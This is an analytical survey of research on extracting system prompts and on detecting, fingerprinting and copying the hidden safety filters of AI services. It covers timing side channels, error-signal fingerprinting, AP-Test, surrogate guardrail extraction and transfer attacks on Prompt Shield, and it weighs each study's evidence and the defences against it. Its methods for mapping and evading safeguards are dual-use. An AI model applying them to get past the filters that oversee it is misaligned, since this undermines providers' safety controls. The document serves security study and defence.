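The simplest defence is a line in the prompt telling the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with known prompts, and the average similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt fell by only 6%, from 0.719 to 0.676. For Claude Opus 4.5, it rose slightly. A long description of known extraction tactics, with instructions for recognising them, reduced similarity by 18%.

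Li and colleagues found a larger effect from a similar instruction because they also measured how many key terms were recovered. The instruction cut the share of key terms recovered by their own extraction method from 50% to 15%, while overall similarity fell only from 81% to 73%. The attacker still got the gist but lost most of the details. However, they did not adapt the attack to the defence, as a real attacker would.

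Output matching uses a program outside the model to compare each answer with the system prompt and block it if they share too much text. When Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito blocked any answer that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, their original attack stopped working on all three models they checked, including GPT-4. They then asked models to disguise the text in a way the researchers could reverse. Recovery was near zero on the smallest model, which could hardly do this, but 35% on a medium-sized model and between 68% and 80% on the largest. Output matching therefore becomes less effective as models get better at following instructions.

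A later study seems to contradict this. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt and had an AI attacker refine its messages over up to 500 rounds of ten messages. Every defence that relied on the model obeying its instructions eventually failed, the last after 277 rounds. After 25 rounds, none of these had leaked all three secrets, so a short test would have made them look much safer than they were. Output matching had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks.

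The program that counted leaks found none because it looked for exact text, just as the filter did. If the model had written a secret in code, the filter would have let it through and the program would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their result shows that output matching reliably stops exact copies, which is useful when the secret is a password and the attacker is unsophisticated. It does not show that no secret got out. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

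Combining the weaker defences also helped. With output matching removed and everything else left in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks obtained fragments of the prompt, but none obtained a secret.

A marker string, often called a canary, is random text that a developer adds to the prompt. If it appears in an answer, the prompt has leaked. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the marker checks in two free security tools, Vigil and Rebuff, with 11,000 messages that they had already confirmed made a test application leak its instructions. With default settings, the checks caught between 0% and 1% of the leaks, depending on the type of attack. Both tools put the marker before the instructions, and the model evidently tended to repeat the instructions without it.

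The researchers then added a line to Rebuff's version that described the marker as a secret and told the model to include it only when someone asked for its instructions. Detection rose to between 41% and 94%. However, the improved check works only if the model follows that line while an attacker is persuading it to ignore other instructions.

OWASP and Deep et al. recommend keeping passwords and access keys out of the prompt. The model can instead call a separate program that holds the key, checks the user's permission, and performs the action. Because the key is never in the model's input, no request can make the model repeat it.

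## What response times and error messages reveal about hidden filters

A filter on the server is harder for an outsider to inspect than a system prompt, because a model can repeat its instructions, while a filter's only visible output is usually a stock refusal. Investigators therefore use side channels, such as the refusal's response time and error code, and check whether its wording repeats.

### Timing an answer that never appears

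A language model writes one token at a time at a fairly steady rate, so a response takes roughly

$$T = t_0 + n s,$$

where $t_0$ is a fixed delay for the network and other preparation, $n$ is the number of tokens written, and $s$ is the time per token in seconds. When a filter blocks an answer, the user doesn't see the text but can still measure $T$. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of how much the model wrote before the service stopped it:

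$$n = \frac{T - t_0}{s}.$$

A result near zero suggests that the service stopped the request before the model wrote anything. A result near the full length suggests either that the service checked the response at the end or that the forbidden part came near the end.

Deng and colleagues took this idea from time-based blind SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, an attacker can add instructions to it. The site may never display the result, but the attacker can make the database pause for five seconds if a guess is correct. A slow response then confirms the guess, and with enough guesses the attacker can extract any data in the database.

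Timing a chatbot is less precise than timing a database. A database pauses for exactly as long as the command specifies, so the attacker can choose a pause that stands out from ordinary delays. A chatbot user can only ask for a longer answer, and models follow such requests loosely. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, wrote 68 tokens on average when Deng and colleagues asked for 50. The correlation between length and response time was 0.84 for GPT-4 but only 0.47 for Microsoft's Bing Chat. Length therefore accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's response times and 22% in Bing's (the squares of the correlations).

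### The *MASTERKEY* experiments

Deng and colleagues had reason to suspect hidden filters in Bard and Bing Chat. In 68,000 queries, known jailbreak prompts succeeded 21% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 7% against GPT-4, but less than 1% of the time against Bard and Bing Chat. Refusals from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also included the policy that the request had violated, while those from Bard and Bing Chat were generic.

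The researchers first sent pairs of ordinary questions as a baseline, specifying the total length of the answers. In the first test, a forbidden question followed an ordinary one. A filter that read the whole message before the model answered would refuse within moments, while a filter on the output would act only when the model reached the forbidden part. The second test put the forbidden question first. The service would stop early if it checked the text during writing, but would take the full time if it checked only the finished answer. In the third test, the researchers asked the model to place a forbidden word at a chosen point in the answer, to see whether the service stopped there.

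The table gives the average response times in seconds.

| Service | Tokens requested, or position of the word | Ordinary questions | Forbidden question last | Forbidden question first | Forbidden word at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 50 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Bard | 100 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Bard | 150 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Bard | 200 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 11.9 |
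| Bing Chat | 50 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| Bing Chat | 100 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Bing Chat | 150 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| Bing Chat | 200 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 4.9 | 22.1 |

Bard's baseline times show how the formula works. An extra 150 tokens added 7.1 seconds, so $s$ was about 0.047 seconds. Writing 50 tokens would then take about 2.4 of the 3.4 seconds, which leaves a fixed delay $t_0$ of about 1.0. With 200 tokens requested and the forbidden question last, the reply took 10.1 seconds, almost as long as an ordinary answer. With the forbidden question first, it took 1.3 seconds, which gives

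$$n = \frac{1.3 - 1.03}{0.047} \approx 6.$$

Bard apparently stopped after about six tokens, but this estimate is rough. The researchers separately measured how many tokens Bard actually wrote, and those measurements give a faster writing speed and a stop after about nine tokens.

Deng and colleagues concluded that both services checked the output and not the input, did so while the reply was being written, and could match keywords as well as analyse meaning. The evidence that the services stopped replies early is strong, since every reply in the second test was far faster than its baseline, but the evidence for the other two conclusions is weaker.

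### How far the figures support the conclusions

The researchers compared each test with its baseline using a z-score, which is the difference between two averages divided by the random variation expected in that difference. A score beyond about 2 in either direction is conventionally significant. They averaged the eight scores in each test, which gave −1.46 in the test for input filtering and −2.45 in the keyword test. They also averaged the p-values (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance), which gave 0.34 and 0.07. On this basis they reported no significant difference from the baseline in either test.

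Averaging hides the differences in two ways. Scores with opposite signs cancel out, and in the keyword test they ranged from −6.85 to +6.02. An average of eight scores also varies less by chance than a single score does, so a smaller value is already significant. A standard way to combine independent scores is

$$Z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_8}{\sqrt{8}},$$

which gives about −4.1 for the input test and −6.9 for the keyword test. Both are highly significant. Taken separately, three of the eight rows in the input test and seven of the eight in the keyword test differ significantly from the baseline.

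These errors weaken the input test less than the keyword test. In all three significant rows of the input test, the reply with the forbidden question was slower than the baseline. A filter that immediately blocked the whole message would have made the reply much faster, so the data are still evidence against that design.

In the keyword test, response time rose as the word came later, which suggests that the services stopped near it. But Bing's replies took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds longer than the baseline for the same position, enough time for Bing to write roughly 20 to 40 tokens. Deng and colleagues had assumed that a word list would act promptly and that a check on meaning would take longer, so by their own reasoning the Bing delays are not evidence for a word list. The assumption is also out of date, because a classifier can now score each token as the model writes it and stop the reply at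 the same word as a list would.

Bing's results in the second test are harder to explain. Its baseline times imply a fixed delay of about 6.7 seconds before the first token, yet it refused in less than 5. Bing normally searched the web before answering, and it may have skipped that step for messages it refused. In that case, $t_0$ was not the same for refusals and answers.

Some of the early stops might have come from the model rather than a filter. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is only a few tokens long, so a model that declined the entire message would also finish in little more than the fixed delay. Timing can therefore show that the service stopped early, but not which layer stopped it.

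The conclusion that neither service filtered inputs has a more basic problem, which is that a filter might have read the messages and allowed these requests while blocking others. It might also have flagged a message without stopping the model, and the service might have acted on the flag only later. Deng and colleagues recognised that their test would fail if a service kept writing after detecting a forbidden request, but they considered this an inefficient design and believed they had ruled it out. As a further check, they asked a question that mentioned a forbidden subject but had a harmless yes-or-no answer. Both services answered, which shows only that no filter blocked that question.

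Microsoft had described input checks a few months earlier. *The new Bing* (2023), last updated in April of that year, explains that the company used classifiers to flag harmful content in search queries, chat prompts and generated responses, and had designed additional prompt classifiers for the chat feature. After a flag, Bing could withhold the generated content, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Bing therefore did classify inputs, though a flag did not necessarily stop the model immediately.

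A working filter can also seem absent. Zhang and colleagues sent requests as images to filters that read only text, so an outsider who tested only with images would have found no sign of those filters.

Deng and colleagues then used their conclusions in an attack that tried to keep suspicious words out of the answer. A model they had trained to write jailbreaks succeeded in 14.5% of queries to Bard and 13.6% of queries to Bing Chat. This large increase doesn't confirm the timing analysis, because the trained model changed much about the prompts besides their effect on the words in the answers.

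### A clearer case in image generation

Timing gives better evidence when the stages of a service take very different amounts of time. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) examines DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, two OpenAI systems that make images from written descriptions. Making an image takes much longer than checking its description, so a refusal before the image stage should come much earlier than a refusal after it.

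Villa and colleagues collected 25 words and names that DALL·E 2 always rejected, and compared each with a slightly misspelled version. DALL·E 2 rejected the correct spellings within a quarter of a second. It also rejected the misspellings, but always later and after less consistent delays. The best explanation is a fast word list followed by a slower check that does not depend on exact spelling. The researchers could not tell how the slower check worked, but suspected that it compared the request's meaning with known harmful topics.

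DALL·E 3 rejected most forbidden requests within five seconds. A small group of rejections came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for a finished image. Researchers inferred that a second filter was examining the image itself. DALL·E 3 also sometimes accepted a request it had previously rejected, or rejected one it had previously accepted. They attributed this inconsistency to the language model that rewrites each request before the image is generated, which can produce different text each time.

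People could also use DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, whose server sent the rewritten request to the user's browser as the model wrote it, although the page never displayed it. This let the researchers time the rewriting and the image generation separately. In 362 ordinary requests, a boundary at 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with only five mistakes. They then collected 40 error messages. Those that mentioned the content policy or a usage limit arrived early, while those that mentioned a "dalle issue" all arrived after the boundary, when an image would probably have existed. The content and timing of the errors therefore supported the same inference about the order of checks. OpenAI's security team acknowledged the report of the leak.

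It is much harder to detect a filter that lets a message through, because the filter then saves no writing time and adds only its own running time. *Persona Guardrail*, which describes a filter built for commercial use, shows how short that time can be. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), 90% of calls to the filter took less than a tenth of a second at every load tested. If $\Delta$ is the delay an investigator wants to detect and $\sigma$ is the usual spread in response times, the number of requests needed with the filter and again without it is roughly

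$$k = 2\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Bard's response times for 50 tokens had a spread of 1.5 seconds, so detecting a filter that adds 0.1 seconds would take about 1,800 requests with the filter on and 1,800 with it off. That many requests would make the delay twice its standard error, a common minimum for detection. An outsider usually can't switch the filter off to make this comparison.

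### Telling a filter's block from the model's refusal

Combining several signals works better than timing alone. William Hackett and Peter Garraghan developed such a method in Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal*. The investigator first sends ten ordinary messages to see how the service normally responds, then ten messages in each of three categories: prompt injection, jailbreaks and toxic language. The researchers chose messages that should trigger a filter but are unlikely to make the model itself refuse.

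The method compares three kinds of signals. The first is the status code, descriptive headers and structure of the reply sent over HTTP, the protocol that apps and websites use to communicate with servers. The second is wording, such as a sentence that repeats exactly. The third is timing, both in total and per token. The method uses a statistical test that compares the whole spread of values in two groups for measurements such as time, and Fisher's exact test for yes-or-no features such as the presence of a header.

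Fisher's test shows why 40 messages can be enough. Suppose a certain header appears in all ten replies to one malicious set and in none of the ten ordinary replies. If the header had nothing to do with the type of message, the chance of all ten landing on the malicious side would be

$$\frac{1}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{1}{184{,}756}.$$

A filter that always announces itself in the same way is therefore easy to detect.

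The researchers tested nine filters with three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and six ways of reporting a block, for a total of 162 configurations. The method detected the filter in all of them and had no false positives in tests without one. HTTP signals alone revealed the filter in 67% of configurations, because some ways of blocking leave the status code and headers unchanged. A language model that read the replies detected the filter in 86%, but it also reported one in 33% of the tests that had none. Timing was the least reliable signal. Models without a filter sometimes give shorter replies to malicious messages, which can look like an early block.

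After detecting a filter, the method records its typical combination of signals as a fingerprint and uses it to classify new refusals. On 100 new messages, Mindgard reports an average F1 score of 98% for separating filter blocks from the model's refusals. F1 combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of reported blocks that really are blocks, and recall $R$ is the share of real blocks that the method reports:

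$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If 50 of 100 refusals are blocks, and the method labels 50 refusals as blocks, 49 of them correctly, then precision, recall and $F_1$ are all 98%.

The F1 score depends on how common blocks are. Suppose the method recognises 98% of blocks and mistakes 2% of the model's refusals for blocks. If only 5% of refusals are blocks, precision falls to about 72% and F1 to about 83%, even though the method's error rates haven't changed. An evenly balanced test would therefore understate how hard it is to study a service where most refusals come from the model.

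The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than the perfect detection rate, because the comparison group without a filter was apparently much smaller than the 162 configurations that had one. The language model's 33% error rate would fit a group of only three tests, one for each model. A method that wrongly reported a filter in one out of five unprotected services would still have about an even chance of passing all three.

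The configurations used real models and real filters, but they were simpler than many commercial services. Each had one filter that always reported a block in the same way. A large provider may use several filters, switch the user to another model instead of refusing, or apply stricter rules to some accounts. It may also train its model and its filters on the same policy, which would make it difficult to find the messages the method depends on, those that trigger the filter but not the model. The results probably apply best to a smaller company that adds a purchased or free filter to a rented model.

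Identifying blocked replies by similar wording can also mistake the model's own refusals for blocks. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues accepted only exact matches with their filter's stock sentence. An outsider has to infer that sentence from the replies, and the model may produce the same one.

### Identifying which filter is in use

*Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes AP-Test, a method that goes further by checking whether a service uses a particular known filter. The investigator needs a copy of that filter, and many filters are free to download. One of them, Llama Guard 3, had more than 335,000 downloads in March 2025.

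Different trained filters make different mistakes. AP-Test runs a copy of the candidate filter on the investigator's own computer and searches for additions to harmless questions that make the filter wrongly label them unsafe. The search also penalises additions that a separate safety model classifies as harmful, so that other filters and the chat model are likely to let the questions through. If a service refuses many of these harmless messages, it is probably using the candidate filter or one derived from it.

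The result is a match score,

$$MS = \left(\frac{\min(r, r_t)}{r_t}\right)^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the share of the test messages that the candidate rejects on its own and $r$ is the share that the service refuses. A score above 0.5 counts as a match. If the candidate rejects every test message, a service must refuse more than about 71% of them to match.

Yang and colleagues used AP-Test to look for four candidate filters in services they had built from two models. Each service had either no filter or one of ten, and AP-Test gave the correct answer every time. It was also right about all 36 combinations of input and output settings, in which each side had one of five filters or none. The output test was less clear-cut because the investigator has to get the model to repeat the message so that the filter will read it. A service using Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44 in the output test for Llama Guard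 2, close to a false match.

AP-Test also detected filters derived from the one it was testing for. Two filters called Aegis, which NVIDIA researchers made by further training the original Llama Guard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 in the Llama Guard test. This makes AP-Test useful against companies that adapt a public filter, and it could help a filter's owner find unauthorised copies. However, a match may identify only a family of filters, not the exact version.

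When the researchers removed the separate safety model's contribution, a service protected by a different filter, WildGuard, refused 86% of the messages meant to identify Llama Guard 3. A filter left out of the experiments could also share the candidate's mistakes and produce a false match.

AP-Test does not cover word lists or a general-purpose model that a company has instructed to act as a filter. It also cannot identify a secret filter, because the investigator needs a copy of the filter to prepare the test messages. It therefore reveals little about large providers' own filters, except possibly that they do not match a public one. A match is serious for a company that uses a public filter, because attackers can then test messages against their own copy. Without a public copy, they would have to train an imitation on the service's decisions.

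### Hiding the signals, and what that costs

A provider can remove many of these clues by using the same sentence, status code and format for refusals at every layer. A stock sentence that only the filter uses still reveals the filter, because a model usually varies its wording. To prevent this, the provider also has to replace the model's own refusals with the stock sentence, which discards any explanation or safer alternative the model offered.

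That loss affects honest users most. Someone who receives a uniform refusal cannot tell whether the request broke a rule, a filter made a mistake, or the account has a problem. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises legitimate users to narrow a blocked request and, if the problem continues, to send support staff the exact safety message and the request ID. The ID is a reasonable compromise, because staff can use it to look up which layer acted without the public message revealing it. Uniform refusals also conflict with how some models are now trained to respond. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training the model to refuse flatly to training it to give whatever help is safe. OpenAI found that this improved both safety and helpfulness, and that it worked especially well for questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

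Buffering, or holding text back until a filter has checked it, can help hide timing and keep blocked text from the user. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for filters that developers can add to their apps, describes buffering as the default and the alternative as "Fast but Less Safe". With buffering at Bard's 2023 speed, a user would have waited about 10 seconds to see any of a 200-token answer, instead of about 1 second for the first words. A server can shorten the wait by releasing text in checked batches. With batches of 20 tokens, the first would have appeared after about 2 seconds, but the batch at which the text stopped would still show roughly where the filter had acted.

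Buffering does not hide the timing of a refusal if the server sends it as soon as a filter blocks the request, so the provider must also delay it. Villa and colleagues explain that random delays are a poor solution because an investigator can repeat the request. The average of $k$ measurements has a random error of only $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, and the shortest time observed will still be longer for a late filter than for an early one. They propose that the server instead choose each refusal's response time from the range that successful requests normally take, so that refusals and answers have the same pattern of response times. However, if a filter blocks the request after the chosen time, the refusal will still arrive late. If a fast word list blocks a harmless request, the user may also have to wait as long as an image would have taken to generate.

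Villa and colleagues also suggest storing rejected requests for a limited time and refusing exact repeats immediately. This would prevent an investigator from averaging many measurements of the same message, and it also saves computing power. However, a message with even a small change would count as new.

Research on a different timing leak shows how a provider can delay a reply without wasting computation. Servers often save their work on a piece of text and reuse it when the same text arrives again, so a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent that text. *Mirage* (2026) proposes reusing the saved work but delaying the reply so that it seems to take as long as a fresh computation. This still saves the provider computation, but affected users lose the faster reply. In the worst case, the server delays every request that reuses a piece of text, and reuse saves users no time.

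When a user appears to be violating its policies, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If the answer fails them, the user receives none of it. Most users do not experience this delay, so an investigator can take it as a sign that a request or an account has attracted attention. OpenAI tells users in its guidance that a check can slow a response, and that a notice about one does not in itself mean they have broken a rule.

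## Copying a hidden filter by querying it

An investigator who cannot obtain a service's filter can try to imitate it by sending the service many messages, recording which ones it blocks, and training a model to make the same decisions. Researchers call this model extraction, and the imitation is a surrogate filter. The surrogate runs on the investigator's own computer, so they can test it as often as they like without the provider seeing the tests. The results are useful only if the original filter behaves the same way, which is harder to establish than the published success rates suggest.

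### From prediction services to spam filters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the modern form of the attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They studied companies such as Amazon and BigML, which trained models on customers' data and answered queries with the models' predictions. They trained models in their own accounts and copied them through the public interface. Copying two Amazon models took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the copies matched the originals on every input the team tested.

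So few queries were enough because the services returned a precise confidence score with each prediction. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, the score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}},$$

where $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the input, and the $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $\beta$ are hidden. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

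Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and $d + 1$ equations are enough to solve for all the hidden values, so a model with two inputs takes three queries. If the service returns only a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", a query shows only which side of the boundary the input is on. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy several kinds of model with more than 99% agreement, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

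A modern text filter has far too many weights for anyone to solve for them this way, so investigators train a surrogate on examples to approximate it. Tramèr and colleagues warned that copying a model that detects spam or malicious software could be a "stepping stone to evasion", and a case of this kind soon followed. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes how Proofpoint's email security product wrote its scores into the headers of messages. Outsiders could collect the scores, train a copy of the classifier, and use it to write emails that the original would rate favourably. Such a copy does not predict what the whole system will do when a customer also uses a second scoring service, which Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes as common.

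### What a high agreement score can hide

Researchers usually judge a copy by how often it makes the same decision as the original. If $f$ is the original, $\hat f$ the copy and $D$ a set of test inputs, then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is 0 when the two decisions match and 1 when they differ. The result depends heavily on the choice of $D$. Tramèr and colleagues used both inputs that resembled the training data and inputs drawn at random from everything the model could accept. The second set has little meaning for a text filter, because random strings of characters are not messages that anyone would send.

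The following invented example shows how a test on ordinary messages can mislead.

| Kind of message | Messages | Original blocks | Copy agrees on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 880 | 0 | 872 | 99% |
| Clearly harmful | 40 | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Near the boundary | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 950 | 95% |

This copy misjudges 40 of the 80 messages near the boundary, which is no better than guessing. Suppose that half of those mistakes are messages it wrongly allows and half are messages it wrongly blocks. It then allows 40 of the borderline messages, and the original blocks 20 of those 40. A borderline message that the copy allows will therefore get past the original half the time, the same as one picked at random.

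The 95% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the original filter blocks few messages. A filter that allowed everything would agree with the original on 92% of these messages.

On a real service, blocks can be much rarer still. At the 0.05% rate in Anthropic's trial, 10,000 ordinary messages would produce about five flags, far too few to train a surrogate. An investigator therefore has to send suspicious messages to find the filter's boundary, which account monitoring is designed to detect.

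In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish two aims in copying a model, accuracy and fidelity. A copy has accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some task, and fidelity if it gives the same output for every input, including the inputs the original gets wrong. A competitor who wants a cheap product needs only accuracy, but an attacker looking for gaps in a filter needs fidelity, because the gaps are the filter's mistakes.

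A copy can score about as well as other copies on tests and still answer less like the original. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying a whole chat model, using 1,000 queries for each. One method produced a copy whose average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning was within a tenth of a percentage point of the best, but whose answers were the least like the original's. Its answers scored 0.073 for similarity, on a scale where unrelated texts get about 0, while the most faithful copy scored 0.349.

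### The Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack

In November 2025 Hongwei Yao and colleagues reported in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* that they had copied the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Their surrogate, Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B, wrote responses to jailbreak and prompt-injection messages, and the commercial chatbot graded each response from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning then trained the surrogate to write responses that earned higher grades. After each round, the program selected the messages on which the surrogate and the chatbot differed most and generated new messages from them.

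That selection step is a sensible answer to the problem in the invented table, because the copy already gets most random queries right and disagreements show where it still needs correction. The researchers report a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in chatbot access fees.

The "rule matching" score compares the surrogate's answers with the chatbot's on multiple-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. The researchers had no access to the providers' safety rules, so they could not compare the surrogate with those. Chat models from different companies learn from similar texts and would probably agree on many such questions without any extraction. Measuring how much of the match came from the attack would require the same Llama model's score before training. Even a perfect match on ethics questions would not show whether a filter blocks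 a particular question about, say, laboratory equipment.

A more direct test used Llama Guard, the public filter, to score how unsafe the responses were. The table gives the average scores, where a higher score means a less safe response.

| Chatbot | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: surrogate | Prompt injections: original | Prompt injections: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
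| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the surrogate's score was eight times ChatGPT's. Surrogates that the team built with older extraction methods scored between 0.254 and 0.317 on the same test, so the new method was an improvement, but its score was still much closer to theirs than to ChatGPT's. The prompt-injection scores are closer together, but similar averages do not show that two systems make similar decisions, because each might respond unsafely to different messages.

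Yao and colleagues also found that the surrogates could tell malicious messages from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy. This makes them fairly good detectors, but extraction is defined by how often a surrogate agrees with the original, which these figures don't measure.

It is also unclear what the surrogate copied, because the chatbots' outputs combine trained refusals with the effects of whatever filters were active. The chatbots' grades of other responses add to the uncertainty, because they reflect the chat model's standard for a good answer, and a separate filter may apply a quite different one. A filter that blocked one narrow category of chemistry questions would have almost no effect on these grades. The surrogate therefore learned mainly to write answers that the chat model graded highly.

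The paper measures how quickly the surrogate learned with a quantity called learning progress, which it prints as

$$LP = \frac{TS_{\text{victim}} - TS_{\text{base}}}{TS_{\text{surrogate}} - TS_{\text{base}}},$$

where $TS$ is the toxicity score of the commercial chatbot (the victim), the untrained model (the base) or the surrogate. This formula appears to be upside down. Suppose the untrained model scores 0.6, the chatbot 0.2 and the surrogate 0.5, so that the surrogate has covered a quarter of the distance. The printed formula gives 4. It would give an even larger number for a surrogate that had learned less, and would divide by zero at the start. Swapping the top and bottom gives 0.25, as one would expect. The results also fit the swapped version better, since the researchers report that progress against ChatGPT on prompt injections rose from 0.73 to 1.0.

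Swapping does not remove every difficulty, because neither version of the formula gives 1.0. In the GPT-4o ratings used for that result, the final surrogate scored 0.470 and ChatGPT scored 0.528, so the surrogate had gone past its target. The researchers may have capped the value at 1 or taken it from a different stage of training, but readers cannot recalculate it because they do not report the untrained model's scores.

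The experiment is good evidence that someone can make an open model's answers more like a commercial chatbot's for a small sum, but weak evidence that anyone has copied a commercial filter. No independent replication appears to have come out by December 2026. A convincing one would put a known filter in front of a model, build a surrogate filter by querying the two together, and compare the filters' decisions message by message, particularly near the boundary between allowed and blocked messages.

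### Weaknesses that carry over from one filter to another

Training a surrogate may be unnecessary if a similar filter is free to download. Filters trained on similar examples tend to share some mistakes, so a weakness found in an open filter may also exist in a closed one, which researchers call transfer. Filters also make different mistakes, which AP-Test uses to identify them, so the amount of transfer between any two is hard to predict without a test.

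In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) measured this for Azure Prompt Shield, a Microsoft filter that reports only whether it detected an attack. They first used eight existing methods that reword a message until a filter misclassifies it. They then repeated the test, using an open filter, Protect AI v2, to help choose which words to change.

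With prompt injections, the average success rate of the eight methods rose from 64% to 70%, and seven of the eight improved. Most of that 70% did not come from transfer. Prompt Shield caught only 59% of the original messages, so 41% would have passed unchanged. Rewording without the open filter added about 23 percentage points, and the open filter's guidance added about 6 more.

The paper's largest relative gain on jailbreaks, 33%, was a rise from 9 successes to 12 in a test set of only 78. The best method after transfer succeeded with 15 of the 78, compared with 12 before transfer. Protect AI v2 was also an odd choice of guide for this part of the test, since its makers state that they did not train it to detect jailbreaks.

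Hackett and colleagues tested only one closed filter, and they describe the reasons for the transfer as unclear. They also assumed that the attacker could send Prompt Shield unlimited queries. The open filter makes the attack more efficient by improving the guesses, but the attacker still has to try each one on the real target, where the provider can see it.

Weaknesses can be easier to find in a surrogate made from part of the target model than in the full model. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Alignment*, argue that safety training creates something like a classifier inside a language model, which decides whether to refuse. They approximated this classifier with half of the open model Llama 2. Attacks that worked on the half-model carried over to the full model 70% of the time, while attacks designed against the full model succeeded 22% of the time. But the researchers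 needed Llama 2's weights to make their copy, and an outsider does not have the weights of a closed model.

### What token probabilities once revealed

Confidence scores made the early prediction services easy to copy, and language models can reveal similar information. For each token it writes, a model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Several providers let developers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In March 2024, two teams independently showed that this feature revealed part of a closed model's design.

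The leak comes from the last step of the calculation,

$$\ell = W h,$$

where $h$ is a list of $d$ numbers that sums up the text so far, and $W$ is a grid of weights that turns it into the list of logits $\ell$, one for each token. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while $d$ is usually a few thousand. All 100,000 logits therefore depend on only $d$ numbers. If $d$ were 1, every list of logits would be a multiple of the same list. In general, once an investigator has $d$ independent lists, every further list is a weighted sum of those. The point at which new lists stop adding anything gives $d$, known as the model's width, which is a clue to its total size.

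The interfaces showed only a few probabilities at a time, but they also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. Using both features, an attacker could reconstruct the whole list. Carlini and colleagues did this with OpenAI's permission. They found that the older models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the weights in their last layers, apart from an unavoidable mathematical ambiguity, for $4 and $12. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish.

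The other team had no such confirmation. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They put the true width at 4,096, because designers usually choose a power of two and any corrupted outputs would push the measurement up. The measurement sets an upper limit on the width, but the exact figure assumes that OpenAI chose a power of two, which it may not have done.

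OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this, each of which limits developers. A provider could remove the option to adjust token scores, but developers use it to keep unwanted words out of answers. It could instead forbid requests that use both features at once, which would keep each available separately and make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random noise to the scores would also help, but it would make them somewhat less useful.

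Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers might do better not to fix the leak. The set of outputs a model can produce acts as its signature, so customers could use it to check which model they are paying for. Outsiders could also use it to detect unannounced changes. If the outputs changed but the signature stayed the same, the provider had probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

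Neither team learned anything about filters or trained refusals, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing a model's last layer. Restricting the interface did not end the leakage. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the scores of the 20 most likely tokens can be enough to predict, better than chance, details that the user's question did not ask about. Providers have to assume that any extra number they return with an answer may reveal more than they intended.

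### Making a copy harder to build or quicker to go out of date

The most dependable defence is for a filter to reveal as little as possible. Proofpoint gave outsiders a precise score for every email, while a chatbot's filter normally shows only that it has blocked something. Experiments in 2016 showed that a filter can still be copied when its scores are hidden, but this takes more queries, which slows the attacker and gives the provider more chances to notice.

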